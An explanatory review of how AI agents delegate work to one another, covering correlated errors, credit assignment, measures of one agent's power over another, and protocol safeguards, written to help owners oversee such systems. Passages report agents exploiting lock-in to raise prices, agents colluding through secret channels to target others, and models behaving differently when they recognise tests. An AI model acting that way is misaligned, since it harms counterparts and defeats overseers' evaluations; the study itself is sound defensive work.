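A backup supplier can be almost worthless if it relies on something the main supplier also uses and the delegator doesn't know this. Two suppliers that each fail on 5 percent of days for unrelated reasons will both be down on 0.25 percent of days. That rises to 5 percent if every failure comes from a server they share. Tomašev and colleagues consider the way AI agents carry out subtasks for one another currently too opaque for robust oversight, and they want delegators to know which onward delegations are active.

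Suppliers may also share a model. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call building every agent on the same base model "the status quo". They explain that using different models takes resources and gives up the benefits of a standard system. In their hypothetical example, a bank runs five fraud-detection agents adapted from one model. Fraudsters find wording that the model consistently misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

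Switching to different base models reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since those models may share training data, design and training methods. Reid and colleagues advise checking whether agents have the same base model, or similar additional training or prompts. They also suggest measuring how much the agents' answers differ, but two agents can express the same idea in different words and so look more independent than they are. A better check is to give the agents the same unfamiliar cases and see whether they get the same ones wrong.

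### How many independent suppliers are there?

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put a number on this overlap. They had ten copies of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B trade in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was correct. If N agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

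N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The correlation (ρ) was about 0.70, so the ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more copies hardly helped, with the measured number of equivalent independent agents staying between 1.41 and 1.48 as the researchers went from five agents to 40. The formula's result can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents there are.

Agents from different model families had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, did almost as well, with an equivalent of 2.05. Much of the overlap seems to come from preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that raters prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The study tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters and used only two-way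 questions about common misconceptions, which may exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes.

Other work suggests that buying from different companies gives limited protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different providers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common, because careful forecasters who share nothing will also miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

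The type of failure matters too. Ten agents on one model may be poor checks on each other's answers but good replacements if one crashes, provided they run on separate servers. If they have different owners, they can also compete on price, so a delegator keeps its leverage over each. But all ten depend on the model's provider, which could raise its price or withdraw the model. An owner can include this dependence on the map by listing each supplier's model, server host and main data source as resources. Removing these resources one at a time would then show which suppliers share them.

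Dependence is harder to read from a deployment's structure when suppliers belong to other firms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that a firm can't see which models its counterparts use unless an agreement requires disclosure. Each firm's logs and monitoring also stop at its own boundary by default. They suggest tracing malicious instructions by tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag as the data passes between agents. The same tags could reveal D if the agents between A and D kept them intact. They also warn that a supplier or customer who appears to be a person may be using an agent, in which case the owner's map is missing an agent.

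### The cost of calculating value

An exact Shapley value requires the value of every possible group. Three agents can form seven non-empty groups, while 20 agents can form more than a million. Language models may also give different answers each time, so a careful owner would have to test each group repeatedly. Removal losses require only 21 runs for 20 agents, and testing every pair of removals would add 190. Sampling some of the possible orders gives an approximate Shapley value, with the number of runs falling between these extremes.

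The structure of the work can rule out many groups in advance. *HiveMind* (2025) studied a team of seven agents arranged in layers of three, three and one. A group can produce an answer only if it has at least one agent in each layer. Of the 128 possible groups, including the empty one, 7 × 7 × 1 = 49 meet this condition. The others are worth zero, so skipping them doesn't change the result. But the number of useful groups still grows rapidly as the layers get larger.

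Jiang and colleagues assign credit from the record of one completed job, without rerunning the team. A language model traces each scored part of the answer back to the agents whose information supported it. If one agent finds the key evidence and another writes the answer from it, they share the credit equally. A third agent that only rewrote the evidence gets none if the answer didn't need the rewriting.

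The researchers tested the method on 50 medical questions with a team of three agents. It needed about 14 model calls per question, compared with 96 for the full Shapley calculation, and its ranking of the agents correlated at 0.81 with the full ranking. Removing agents one at a time took 55 calls and had a correlation of only 0.58, partly because removal undervalues two agents that can each cover for the other. The researchers had designed this team so that the agents worked independently, which made the task easier. In four more complicated workflows, they planted false information in each agent's work and measured how far the team's score fell. When the false information was moderate or strong, the drop closely matched the method's ranking, with an average correlation of 0.87.

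This approach is seriously limited as a measure of leverage because a record of completed work contains only the agents that took part. If A and B do the job while C waits, the method would presumably give A and B 40 each, as if C didn't exist. An owner can use it to see who contributed to a result, but still needs the map to see who could have replaced them.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) also uses Shapley values to divide a team's score, and gives negative values to agents that make the team worse. Such an agent may still have power over the others if it holds the only login they need. In a long task, an agent often can't see what its work will eventually be worth (*Shapley-Coop*, 2025), so agents with different owners may also disagree about the values that go into the calculation.

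Dividing a large system into parts can also reduce the work of checking it. Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021), in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, look for groups of agents that take no input from outside the group. An owner could examine these groups first, then the agents that rely on them, and so on. In their framework, checking the whole system at once takes exponential time. They assume that agents follow fixed rules and that the same actions in the same situation always have the same result, so the method would need changes for language-model agents.

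A single dependence graph may not be enough for a system whose dependences change as it works. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) uses graphs whose arrows depend on the current situation and gives a way to estimate them from data. It also calculates how many steps pass before one agent's action can affect another. That delay could indicate how long an owner has to find a replacement before a failure spreads. The method is for training cooperative agents by trial and error, so it may not work as well for agents that negotiate in ordinary language.

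### Does structure predict exploitation?

No published study appears to have shown that any of these measures predicts which language-model agents will exploit others. The closest evidence comes from the laboratory networks of the 1980s and 1990s, where people in strong positions earned more. The studies of language-model teams above link structure to the spread of errors and to falling scores, neither of which involves an agent using its position to get something that another would otherwise refuse.

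Position alone is also likely to be a weak predictor. Every king in Borah's shared-pool game had the same power, but different models used it very differently. For now, an owner can use the map to decide which agents to examine first. In the firm that sells company reports, that would be the filing agent.

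## Can one agent's power over another be tested before it is used?

A map of a deployment can single out an agent such as the filing agent, but it doesn't show how much harm that agent could do. To estimate the harm, an owner can calculate what would happen if the agent stopped cooperating, or run a test in which it stops.

### One-step adversarial power

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error to earn rewards. For groups of such agents, Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define power as the most that one agent could take from another by acting against it for a single step. They call this one-step adversarial power. For an agent j that might act against an agent i, it is

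power of j over i = (r + E[U]) − min over a of (r_a + E[U_a]).

Both brackets start from the same state of the task:

- r is the reward that i receives in this step if every agent follows its policy, meaning its normal rule for choosing actions.
- E[U] is the total reward that i can then expect from later steps. Rewards further in the future may count for less.
- a is any action that j could take in this step, and r_a is i's reward if j takes it while everyone else follows their policy.
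- E[U_a] is what i can expect after that, once j has gone back to its own policy.
- "min" picks out the action that leaves i with the lowest total.

An action by j counts the same whatever causes it, whether a crash, an attack or a change in j's incentives.

Li and Dennis illustrate the measure with a game they call Attack-Defense. Two players each choose X, Y or Z once, at the same time. The table shows what a player earns and is the same for both.

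| Player's own action | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (produce) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y (defend) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z (attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both players choose X, each earns 3, but either could reduce the other's earnings to zero by choosing Z instead, so each has a power of 3 over the other. A player that chooses Y earns only 2, but the other player can't reduce that amount and so has zero power over the player that chose Y.

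An attacker also earns nothing, so it would have to give up 3 to make the other player lose 3. Its threat to attack wouldn't be credible, so this power gives it no leverage.

In a larger version of the game, a player can trade earnings for safety in smaller steps. The player's five productive options earn 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, and expose it to possible losses of 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.5 and 0, respectively. Giving up the first half point of earnings reduces the possible loss by 2.5, while giving up the last half point reduces it by only 0.5.

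### Affecting an agent without having power over it

An agent can affect another agent's reward without having power over that agent. If every action open to j reduces i's reward by 10, j's choice makes no difference to i, so j's power over i is zero. For example, a payment platform might deduct a fixed fee of 10 from every job. If its software cannot change the fee or block a payment, the platform affects A's earnings but has no power over A in this sense.

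The calculation starts from j's normal behaviour, so j also scores zero if it already treats i as badly as it can. In the Attack-Defense game, for example, a player that always chooses Z leaves a producer with nothing and cannot make things worse. A low score can therefore mean either that j has no power over i or that j is already using all of it. An owner should check what i is earning as well as how much more i could lose.

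Agents can also perform well while the measured power over them is high. Li and Dennis had two agents make soup in a simulated kitchen, where one could spoil the other's soup by putting the wrong ingredient in a shared pot. In a more dangerous version, the wrong ingredient caused an explosion that lost the agents 100,000 points. Agents trained only for reward earned about 105 points in both versions. The power over each agent, added up over all the steps, averaged about 210 in the ordinary kitchen. In the dangerous one, it averaged about 140,000 for one agent and 242,000 for the other.

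### The example with A, B and C

Suppose A and B agree on a price of 30, which A pays on delivery, so A expects to keep 70. If B pulls out before starting, A can hire C and keep 60, so it loses 10. If B pulls out after starting, the switching cost leaves A with 30, so it loses 40.

A good price therefore doesn't remove dependence, and it even raises the measured loss because A has more to lose. At a price of 60, A would keep 40 if B finished and 30 if B pulled out after starting, a loss of only 10. A failure leaves A with the same 30 at either price, so the amount left is as useful to know as the loss.

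B's power also depends on the payment terms. If A had paid the 30 in advance and couldn't recover it, B's withdrawal after starting would take A from 70 to zero. If A paid on delivery but B could withdraw and leak A's files in the same step, costing A another 50, A would fall from 70 to −20, and B's power would be 90, three times its fee.

These figures apply when one action can end the job for good, as cancelling a contract might. If B instead missed a single step and then carried on as normal, A might lose very little.

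### Why influence is not the same as power

Researchers have also tried to measure influence, which can be helpful or harmless. Early measures did not take rewards into account. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) measured how much one agent's action changes the probabilities of another agent's next actions. On average, this equals the mutual information between their actions, or how much knowing one action helps to predict the other. Agents that earned a bonus for influencing others learned to cooperate better. In one game, an influential agent moved only when it was chasing an apple, so the others could infer from its movements that apples were available. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that influence might also be non-cooperative.

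*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues this line of work by measuring an agent's potential influence on what other agents do next. It still does not measure what those agents could lose.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, measured how much one agent's policy affects another agent's reward. Their Level of Influence is the mutual information between that policy and that reward, given the rewarded agent's own policy. It is zero if the other agent's policy makes no difference to the reward. They designed it to show where training with a wider variety of partners would help most, and it predicted this well within each of four games.

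Level of Influence doesn't measure how much B can change A's reward, however. Suppose B follows one of two policies with equal probability, and A earns 0 under one and 100 under the other. A's reward reveals which policy B followed, so the Level of Influence is 1 bit. If the rewards were 99 and 100 instead, it would still be 1 bit, as long as the calculation treated them as different values. Chen and colleagues also warn that their estimates vary a lot and that scores from different games aren't comparable.

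*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) defines a measure called value influence, which distinguishes help from harm. It is the payoff an agent can expect after another agent's action, minus the average payoff it could expect from the other's normal behaviour. Suppose A has locked itself in with B at a price of 30. B normally delivers on time in 90 percent of jobs, leaving A with 70, and late in the rest, leaving A with 50, so A can expect 68 on average. Delivering on time then has a value influence of +2, and delivering late has −18. If B pulls out, A is left with 30, so pulling out has a value influence of −38.

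Zhou, Hong and Kao describe one-step adversarial power as the lowest value influence among all the actions an agent could take. B's power here is therefore 38, even if B has never withdrawn from a job.

| Measure | Shows how much is at stake? | Tells help from harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between actions | No | No |
| Level of Influence | No | No |
| Value influence | Yes | Yes |
| One-step adversarial power | Yes | Counts only harm |

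*Mapping Power Relations* (2025) instead uses a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how much of the possible variation in one player's payoff another player controls alone, with 1 meaning complete control. The fixed scale makes scores easier to compare, but the measure counts the capacity to favour the other player as well as to harm them.

### Replacing or silencing an agent

Most owners of language-model agents have neither a simulator nor an exact reward, but they can run a sample of jobs with and without one agent. This kind of test measures removal loss, and the result depends on what the tester does to the agent.

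*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of measuring an agent's importance in teams of GPT-5.4 agents. One was to remove the agent, and another was to give it a different model but keep its role and tools. In teams with an orchestrator, removal made a few roles look far more important than the rest, while replacement spread importance more evenly. Replacement is closer to a test of dependence because it shows how much the team needs that particular supplier, whereas removal shows how much it needs the role.

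A shortcut is to have a language model guess what would have happened without the agent. On planning tasks set in Minecraft, these guesses disagreed with the real runs in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the team failed. GPT-5.4 guessed no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. An owner who relied on these guesses would probably underestimate how much the team depends on the agent.

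A fair test also lets the remaining agents adapt. In *PublicAgent* (2025), researchers removed one specialist at a time from a data-analysis system, and the orchestrator took over its work. Depending on the model, reports written without the analysis agent lost 76 to 100 percent of comparisons with the full system's reports. The orchestrator was a poor substitute, but the loss rates don't measure how much worse its reports were, because even a slightly worse report could lose every comparison.

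Some teams can't run without one of their members, and *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that removal is undefined for them. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) adds that deleting an agent changes what every agent that reads its work receives. Removal therefore measures the value of the agent's presence rather than of any particular message. To find out when an agent matters most, a tester can block its messages one at a time.

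In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blocked, delayed or damaged messages in more than 29,000 runs. Teams with a flat layout still completed 53.0 percent of their tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for teams working in sequence and 3.2 percent for hierarchies. The flat layout did better mainly when it gave later agents another way to get the evidence they needed.

It also mattered when information went missing. In administrative tasks, teams working in sequence or in a hierarchy succeeded in 34.7 to 75.9 percent of runs when a tool's results went missing, but never when the evidence for the final check did. The flat teams succeeded in at least 94.4 percent of runs without that evidence. An agent can therefore have far more power when it holds the last piece of evidence than it had earlier in the same task.

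About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share was 76.2 percent when a message arrived with part of its content missing. Testers should therefore remove parts of messages as well as block whole ones, and check the final result instead of waiting for an error.

Silencing an agent shows how much harm its failure would cause, which may be less than the harm it could do on purpose. For example, false data from B can harm A more than missing data, because A may publish it. A tester could better estimate B's full power by replacing B with an agent instructed to do as much damage as possible without being obvious.

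### Changing an agent's alternatives

Replacement tests measure power, but they don't show whether an agent would use it to get better terms. For that, a tester can vary what A could get elsewhere, keep everything else the same and watch what B charges. In the example, suppose B hasn't started and both agents know C's price. Bargaining theory then predicts these prices for B:

| C's price | If A's alternative is its disagreement payoff | If it is only an outside option |
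|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 | 50 | 60 |
| C unavailable | 60 | 60 |

If B raises its price as A's alternatives get worse, B is using A's dependence to get better terms. How the price rises also shows which theory describes B better. If the price stays the same, that suggests B doesn't respond to A's alternatives, at least when it learns about them this way. The tester should state B's costs clearly, because otherwise B might take a high price from C as a sign that the work is difficult.

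The house sale in Shah and colleagues' study was a test of this kind, and it shows why a test should record more than the final price. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high demands, with some models asking as much as $235,000. An owner who saw only the opening offers might have thought them strong. Each version of the test also needs many runs because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent can respond differently under identical conditions.

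A reassuring test result applies only to the model and instructions tested. B's owner could switch to a model that bargains harder without changing A's position.

### Asking a copy of the agent

A tester can also start a fresh copy of an agent at the point where its counterpart is locked in, and ask for its next move. Yao and colleagues tested buyers this way with a seller that had already invested. Each copy received the same instructions as a buyer in the full game, then the requests a buyer would get after the seller's decision. This method can test situations that never occur in ordinary play.

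It is better to test an agent by having it make a move than by asking what it would do. An agent that can explain its leverage may still fail to use it, as the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations failed to profit from what they knew. It may also promise to be fair and then demand more when it has to name a price.

The copy needs the same instructions, memory and tools as the working agent, or its answers may not show how the working agent would behave. An owner can easily arrange this for their own agent. To test B, A's owner would need B's owner to cooperate, and B's owner could supply a copy with milder instructions than the working B has.

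### Warning signs in a running system

Once agents are at work, an owner can look for signs that one of them is using its leverage, though each sign also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises after lock-in | The task is larger than described, or computing costs have risen | What new customers pay for the same work |
| Repeated renegotiation | The instructions were vague or have changed | Whether anything changed before each request |
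| Selective delay | Network faults, busy servers or a queue of other work | Delays on jobs where the delegator could easily switch |

A price rise after lock-in fits a familiar pattern in economics. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes how sellers may "invest then harvest", offering low prices to win customers and charging more once switching is costly. A customer could still pay less overall if the early discount was large enough, so an owner should compare the total price with what other suppliers would charge.

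Long negotiations are weaker evidence. In the setting Liang and Xu studied, theory predicts agreement within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both sides, but their agents averaged nearly three. So a third round may be ordinary slowness. Reopening a price both sides have already accepted is more suspicious, especially just before a deadline.

Delay is probably the hardest sign to interpret. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues list several technical causes, including lost messages, timeouts and context that expires before an agent can use it. But a crowded server delays everyone's work, while an agent using delay as leverage would have reason to delay only customers with urgent deadlines and no alternative.

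No published study appears to have tested how accurately these signs indicate leverage. False alarms could easily outnumber real cases. Suppose delegatees exploit lock-in on 20 of 1,000 jobs, and half of those jobs show a late price rise. If 5 percent of the other 980 jobs also show one for unrelated reasons, the owner will see 10 real cases and 49 false alarms. It therefore makes more sense to follow up a warning sign with a test than to accuse the delegatee.

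One test is to reveal A's deadline to B in a random half of jobs. Network faults and rising costs should affect both halves equally. If price rises and delays are much more common when B knows the deadline, B is probably responding to A's urgency. B might still have an innocent reason, such as having to postpone other jobs to do urgent work.

### Where the tests fall short

One-step adversarial power covers only single-step deviations, and Li and Dennis leave longer ones to future work. A might lose almost nothing if B delays for one day, but could lose the client if the delay lasts ten. Testing one step at a time could therefore miss B's power to harm A cumulatively.

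The measure also considers one agent at a time, so, like removal loss, it misses what agents can do together. Before work starts, B alone can make A lose only 10, but B and C together can make it lose the full 70. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which four agents collected apples and could freeze a neighbour for five steps. When two of them had a secret way to communicate, they could spare each other and target the other two. A measure of how equally the four shared the rewards fell from 0.94 to 0.67.

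When there are more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power the others have over each one. The average can hide a serious threat from a single agent. If one of ten other agents could make A lose 70 and the rest could do no harm, the average would be only 7. An owner should also look at the largest value.

The calculation also requires known rewards and a way to return to the same state and try another action. Li and Dennis's method for training agents to limit this power uses a simulator that can be reset. Their kitchen agents have six actions, but a language-model agent can write almost any message, so a search for B's worst action will probably miss some possibilities. The measured power is therefore better read as a minimum. Real jobs may also include steps that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, so the tester needs a safe copy of the environment.

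Finally, agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. Tomašev and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models tailored their behaviour to evaluations, so the claim in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents cannot, for the foreseeable future, tell a laboratory from the real world seems too strong. The problem is smaller when a tester removes or silences B, because the result doesn't depend on B's choices. It is greater when the tester varies A's alternatives or questions a copy of B, since an agent that recognised the test could offer better terms than it would in a real deal.

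## What limits leverage, and what do the limits cost?

The simplest limit on another agent's leverage is a good alternative to dealing with that agent. In the example, C's availability is worth 30 per job to A under one bargaining theory and 20 under the other, even if C never does any work.

Once B has started, C is a weaker alternative because switching would reduce A's payoff from C by 30. If A could avoid that loss, its share would rise by 15 (from 55 to 70) with C as a disagreement payoff, or by 20 (from 40 to 60) with C as an outside option.

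B loses everything that A gains this way, because the report still sells for 100, B still spends 20 on the data, and the total gain is still 80. Keeping C ready may shrink the total. If C has to leave computing power worth 5 idle, the three agents together gain only 75, although A can still end up with more than it would have without C.

### When a second supplier adds value

C adds to the total when it saves a job that would otherwise fail. Suppose that in one job out of ten, B breaks down after starting, which would leave A with no report to sell. If C takes over, A can still finish the report, and 30 is left after paying 40 for the work and 30 for the switch. C therefore adds an average of 3 per job, or 6 if switching is free. Keeping C ready at a cost of 5 is wasteful overall if switching costs 30 and worthwhile if it is free, though A might be willing to pay for it in both cases.

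A second supplier can also discourage the main one from investing. Suppose B's only cost is a tool that it must build for 30 before it and A agree on a price. The job creates 100 if B does it, or 70 after the cost of the tool, and 60 if C does it, so B should build the tool. Without C, A and B would split the 100 equally, and B would keep 20 after paying for the tool. If the 60 from C counts as A's disagreement payoff, B could charge only 20 and would lose 10, so it would refuse to build the tool. A would then hire C, and the total would fall from 70 to 60. If the 60 is only an outside option, B could charge 40 and would still build the tool.

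Giving C some of the work may be the cheapest way to keep it available. If B charges 30 and C charges 40, and A sends C one job in ten, A pays an average of 1 more per job. The average cost of doing the work also rises by 2 per job, because C's costs are 20 higher than B's. In return, A learns whether C can do the work.

### Training agents to limit others' power over them

Owners can also build a limit into the agents themselves. Li and Dennis train each agent to maximise

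task reward − λ × power,

where power is the one-step adversarial power that others have over the agent, added up over the task, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. A weight of zero gives ordinary training. Higher weights make the agent give up more reward for safety.

In the Attack-Defense game, producing earns 3 but lets the other player take away all 3, so it is worth 3 − 3λ, where λ is the weight the agent puts on that exposure. Defending earns a safe 2. The agent should therefore produce if λ is below one-third and defend if it is above. In the larger version of the game, the best option changes at weights of 0.2, 0.4, about 0.67 and 1, and at each change the agent gives up another half point of earnings to reduce its exposure.

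It isn't obvious that agents with this objective can settle into stable behaviour. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary finite games, but here an agent's payoff also depends on what would have happened if another agent had acted differently. Li and Dennis therefore describe a second game in which an attacker sometimes, at random, takes control of one of the other agents for a single step. In a one-step game, an attack with probability λ reduces an agent's expected payoff by λ times the power held over it, which is exactly the penalty. Nash's theorem applies to this second game, and working backwards from the last step then gives an equilibrium for the original objective. For longer games, the published proof seems to omit a factor equal to the number of steps, so λ would not be exactly the probability of an attack. Whether an equilibrium exists doesn't appear to depend on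 this factor.

The penalty also has to apply at every point in the task, including points that agents reach only after a failure. Suppose agents work separately because an assembly line would let any one of them stop production. If the penalty applied only at the start, they would have no reason to stay separate after one of them failed, and would form an assembly line just when they had evidence that an agent was unreliable.

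Li and Dennis tested two ways of training for this objective. Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) exposes agents to actual attacks:

1. Choose one agent to train and another to attack it.
2. Run the task. At each step, with probability λ, replace the second agent's normal action with the one that should hurt the first agent most.
3. Use the run to update only the first agent's policy.
4. Swap the roles and repeat, while separately training the attackers to find more harmful actions.

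Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates the penalty directly:

1. At each step, estimate what the agent will earn now and later if everyone behaves normally.
2. Go back to the same state and estimate what it would earn if the other agent took its most harmful action.
3. Multiply the difference by λ and subtract it from the agent's reward for that step.
4. Update the agent's policy using the reduced reward, while training the attackers as in SBPR.

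SBPR is simpler, but it learns slowly about rare disasters. If the probability of an attack at each step (λ) is 0.0001 and a run has 105 steps, an attack occurs in about one run in 95. PRIM accounts for a possible attack at every step and scales down its effect, which makes the training signal steadier, but it requires a resettable simulator.

At every weight tested, both methods found the best choice in the larger Attack-Defense game and in a game where an agent divides five coins among bins. A coin earns more in a bin that several agents share, but any of those agents can destroy it.

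The simulated kitchen was a harder test. Two agents could make nine soups if one used a shared pot and the other used its own, eight if each used its own, and seven if they worked as an assembly line at the shared pot. The table shows averages from five training runs. λ was 0.25 in the ordinary kitchen and 0.0001 in the version where a wrong ingredient caused an explosion.

| Training | Reward, ordinary kitchen | Power over each agent | Reward, explosive kitchen | Power over each agent |
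|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 and 71 | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 and 77 | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, PRIM cut the power over each agent by about 60 percent and reduced the reward by 10 percent, roughly the loss we would expect if the agents went from nine soups to eight. In the explosive kitchen, it almost eliminated the danger with the same loss of reward. SBPR left the average power about as high as ordinary training did. According to the abstract, both methods avoid catastrophes, but these figures support that claim only for PRIM. With a cruder attacker that always pressed the same button, SBPR lowered power to around 200, but the reward fell to 65.5.

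### One limit for several dangers

Li and Dennis argue that one penalty protects against failures, attacks and changed incentives, because the measure of power doesn't depend on why an agent misbehaves. This is useful to an owner who can't tell in advance which will happen, but it can also lead to more protection than the owner needs. The penalty is based on the most harmful action, and a crash usually does less damage than sabotage. In the Attack-Defense game, an agent that defends gives up a third of its earnings to guard against a threat that isn't credible.

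The evidence comes from small games in which the agents cooperated. None of the agents was a language model, and the largest test had only two agents. The equilibrium result covers agents with conflicting aims, but the main experiments don't.

A delegator could still use the formula to compare plans without training anything. Suppose A has agreed to pay B 30, and can spend 5 on saving B's work as it goes so that C could take over at no extra cost. Without the saved work, A keeps 70 if all goes well and could lose 40 of that. With it, A keeps 65 and could lose 10 of that. Saving the work is better if λ is above one-sixth, which in this simple case means A expects B to drop out of more than one job in six.

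### Designing the delegation

Tomašev and colleagues propose safeguards that delegators could arrange before work begins. They reason from human organisations and existing technology and report no experiments, so the case for each safeguard depends on how sound that reasoning is.

One proposal is to split any subtask whose result is too subjective or takes too many resources to check, until each piece fits an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. A delegatee that can't supply the required evidence should decline the job at the start. These checks take away the delegatee's advantage of being the only agent that knows whether the work is good. But somebody still has to judge some work as a whole, because a report, for example, can contain ten correct facts and still reach a foolish conclusion.

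The proposed two-sided contracts also require progress reports, impose automatic penalties for a breach, and define when unforeseen outside events allow the parties to renegotiate. The renegotiation clause protects an agent whose costs suddenly rise, but it conflicts with the non-renegotiable options that led sellers in the hold-up experiments to invest. A contract would probably need to define the qualifying events narrowly, or either side could use the clause to reopen the price once the other was locked in.

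Tomašev and colleagues also want delegators to be able to replace a delegatee during the work if it slows down, overspends, fails a check or stops responding. The contract could name a backup agent that takes over automatically after a missed deadline. If A has to find a replacement by auction, the agent that defaulted might have to pay the difference in price. In the example, that difference would not cover A's loss. If B drops out after starting, C charges 10 more than B's 30 and A also pays 30 to switch, so B would have to pay 40 to leave A no worse off.

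If switching is easy, agents might pass a job back and forth or flood the market with reassigned work. Suggested remedies include waiting periods and higher fees for frequent changes. These would make switching harder again and restore some of B's leverage, so a market should probably apply them only to repeated changes.

One recommendation for work that can't be undone is to stop or ask a person instead of automatically hiring a replacement agent. A replacement that resends a payment, for example, could do more harm than the first agent's failure.

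Narrow permissions limit what a delegatee can threaten. Under the proposal, an agent handling sensitive data gets access only for the current task, and can pass on only the part of that access its own delegatee needs. For example, the agent might be allowed only to read certain rows of a database. In the earlier example without C, B's ability to leak A's files raised B's price from 60 to 80. If B never had the files, A would save that 20, whether or not B intended to leak them.

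Narrow permissions can slow the work if B has to keep asking for access, and they make B depend more on A replying quickly. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest cancelling an agent's access automatically if its reputation suddenly drops. That would contain a compromised agent, but a competitor could trigger it with false complaints.

### Staged payment and portable context

The timing of payment determines which side risks a loss. If A pays B's fee of 30 in advance, A can lose all of it, whereas if A pays on delivery, B can lose the 20 it spent on the work. If they instead divide the job into five equal stages, with B spending 4 on each and A paying 6 after it, B never has more than 4 of unpaid costs at risk.

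But if B leaves after four stages, A has paid 24 for work that may be useless until somebody finishes it. Staged payment therefore protects the delegator only if each stage is useful on its own or another agent can continue from it.

Portable context lets another agent continue B's unfinished work. Tomašev and colleagues want snapshots of unfinished work to have a standard format, along with partial payment and a way to verify how much of the task is complete. With perfect portability, B would lose the 15 or 20 that A gained from free switching, so B's owner has a reason beyond trade secrets to withhold the record or charge more at the start. If the contract already fixes the price and neither side can reopen it, portability barely improves A's bargaining position but still helps if B fails.

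### What current protocols support

Agents with different owners can use these safeguards only if the software connecting the agents supports them. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025, handles delegation between agents, MCP handles their access to tools, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles permission to spend money. The table separates what the specifications provide from what developers have built or tested.

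| Safeguard | In the specifications | Built or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and cancelling delegatees | A2A provides both | Working software kits |
| Moving unfinished work | A2A shares messages and outputs, but not memory or plans | Only a proposal for a saved-work format |
| Narrowing permissions at each handoff | Not in MCP, though separate token formats allow it | Little support from identity providers |
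| Capping spending | AP2 provides it | Researchers' own test system |
| Holding payment until approval | A draft standard | Tests on a local blockchain, and a similar system in live use |

A2A is the most useful of these for finding alternatives. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that each agent publishes a card listing its skills, its address and how to log in. A delegator can then follow the state of a task and ask to cancel it. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, an agent may not support cancellation, so A should check this before delegating to B.

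If A cancels the task, it doesn't get what B has learned. Ghumare notes that the protocol gives an agent no access to the other agent's tools, memory or internal plan. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, version 1.0 lets a delegator that has lost a task's identifier find it in a list. A can then reconnect to B's work, but this doesn't transfer the work to C.

An agent card can also suggest an alternative that isn't real. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that neither A2A nor MCP lets an agent prove that it has the capabilities it declares. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. A delegator that counts cards may therefore overestimate how many suppliers it has.

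Developers can fill some of the gaps, because A2A accepts extensions that add new data and task states. Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined five protocols in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* and found that none of them has built-in rules for when to pass a decision to a person. An owner who wants an irreversible task to stop for human approval has to build that rule separately.

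MCP's permissions are too broad for the narrow access described above. Tomašev and colleagues write that it gives a caller either full use of a tool or none. They propose tokens that each delegator can restrict further before passing them on, for example to reading a single folder. Macaroons and Biscuits are existing token formats with this property, but *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reported in March that no major identity provider supported either natively. The limits also have to carry over between protocols. If A limits B through A2A, B can easily bypass the limits unless they also apply to its tool calls through MCP.

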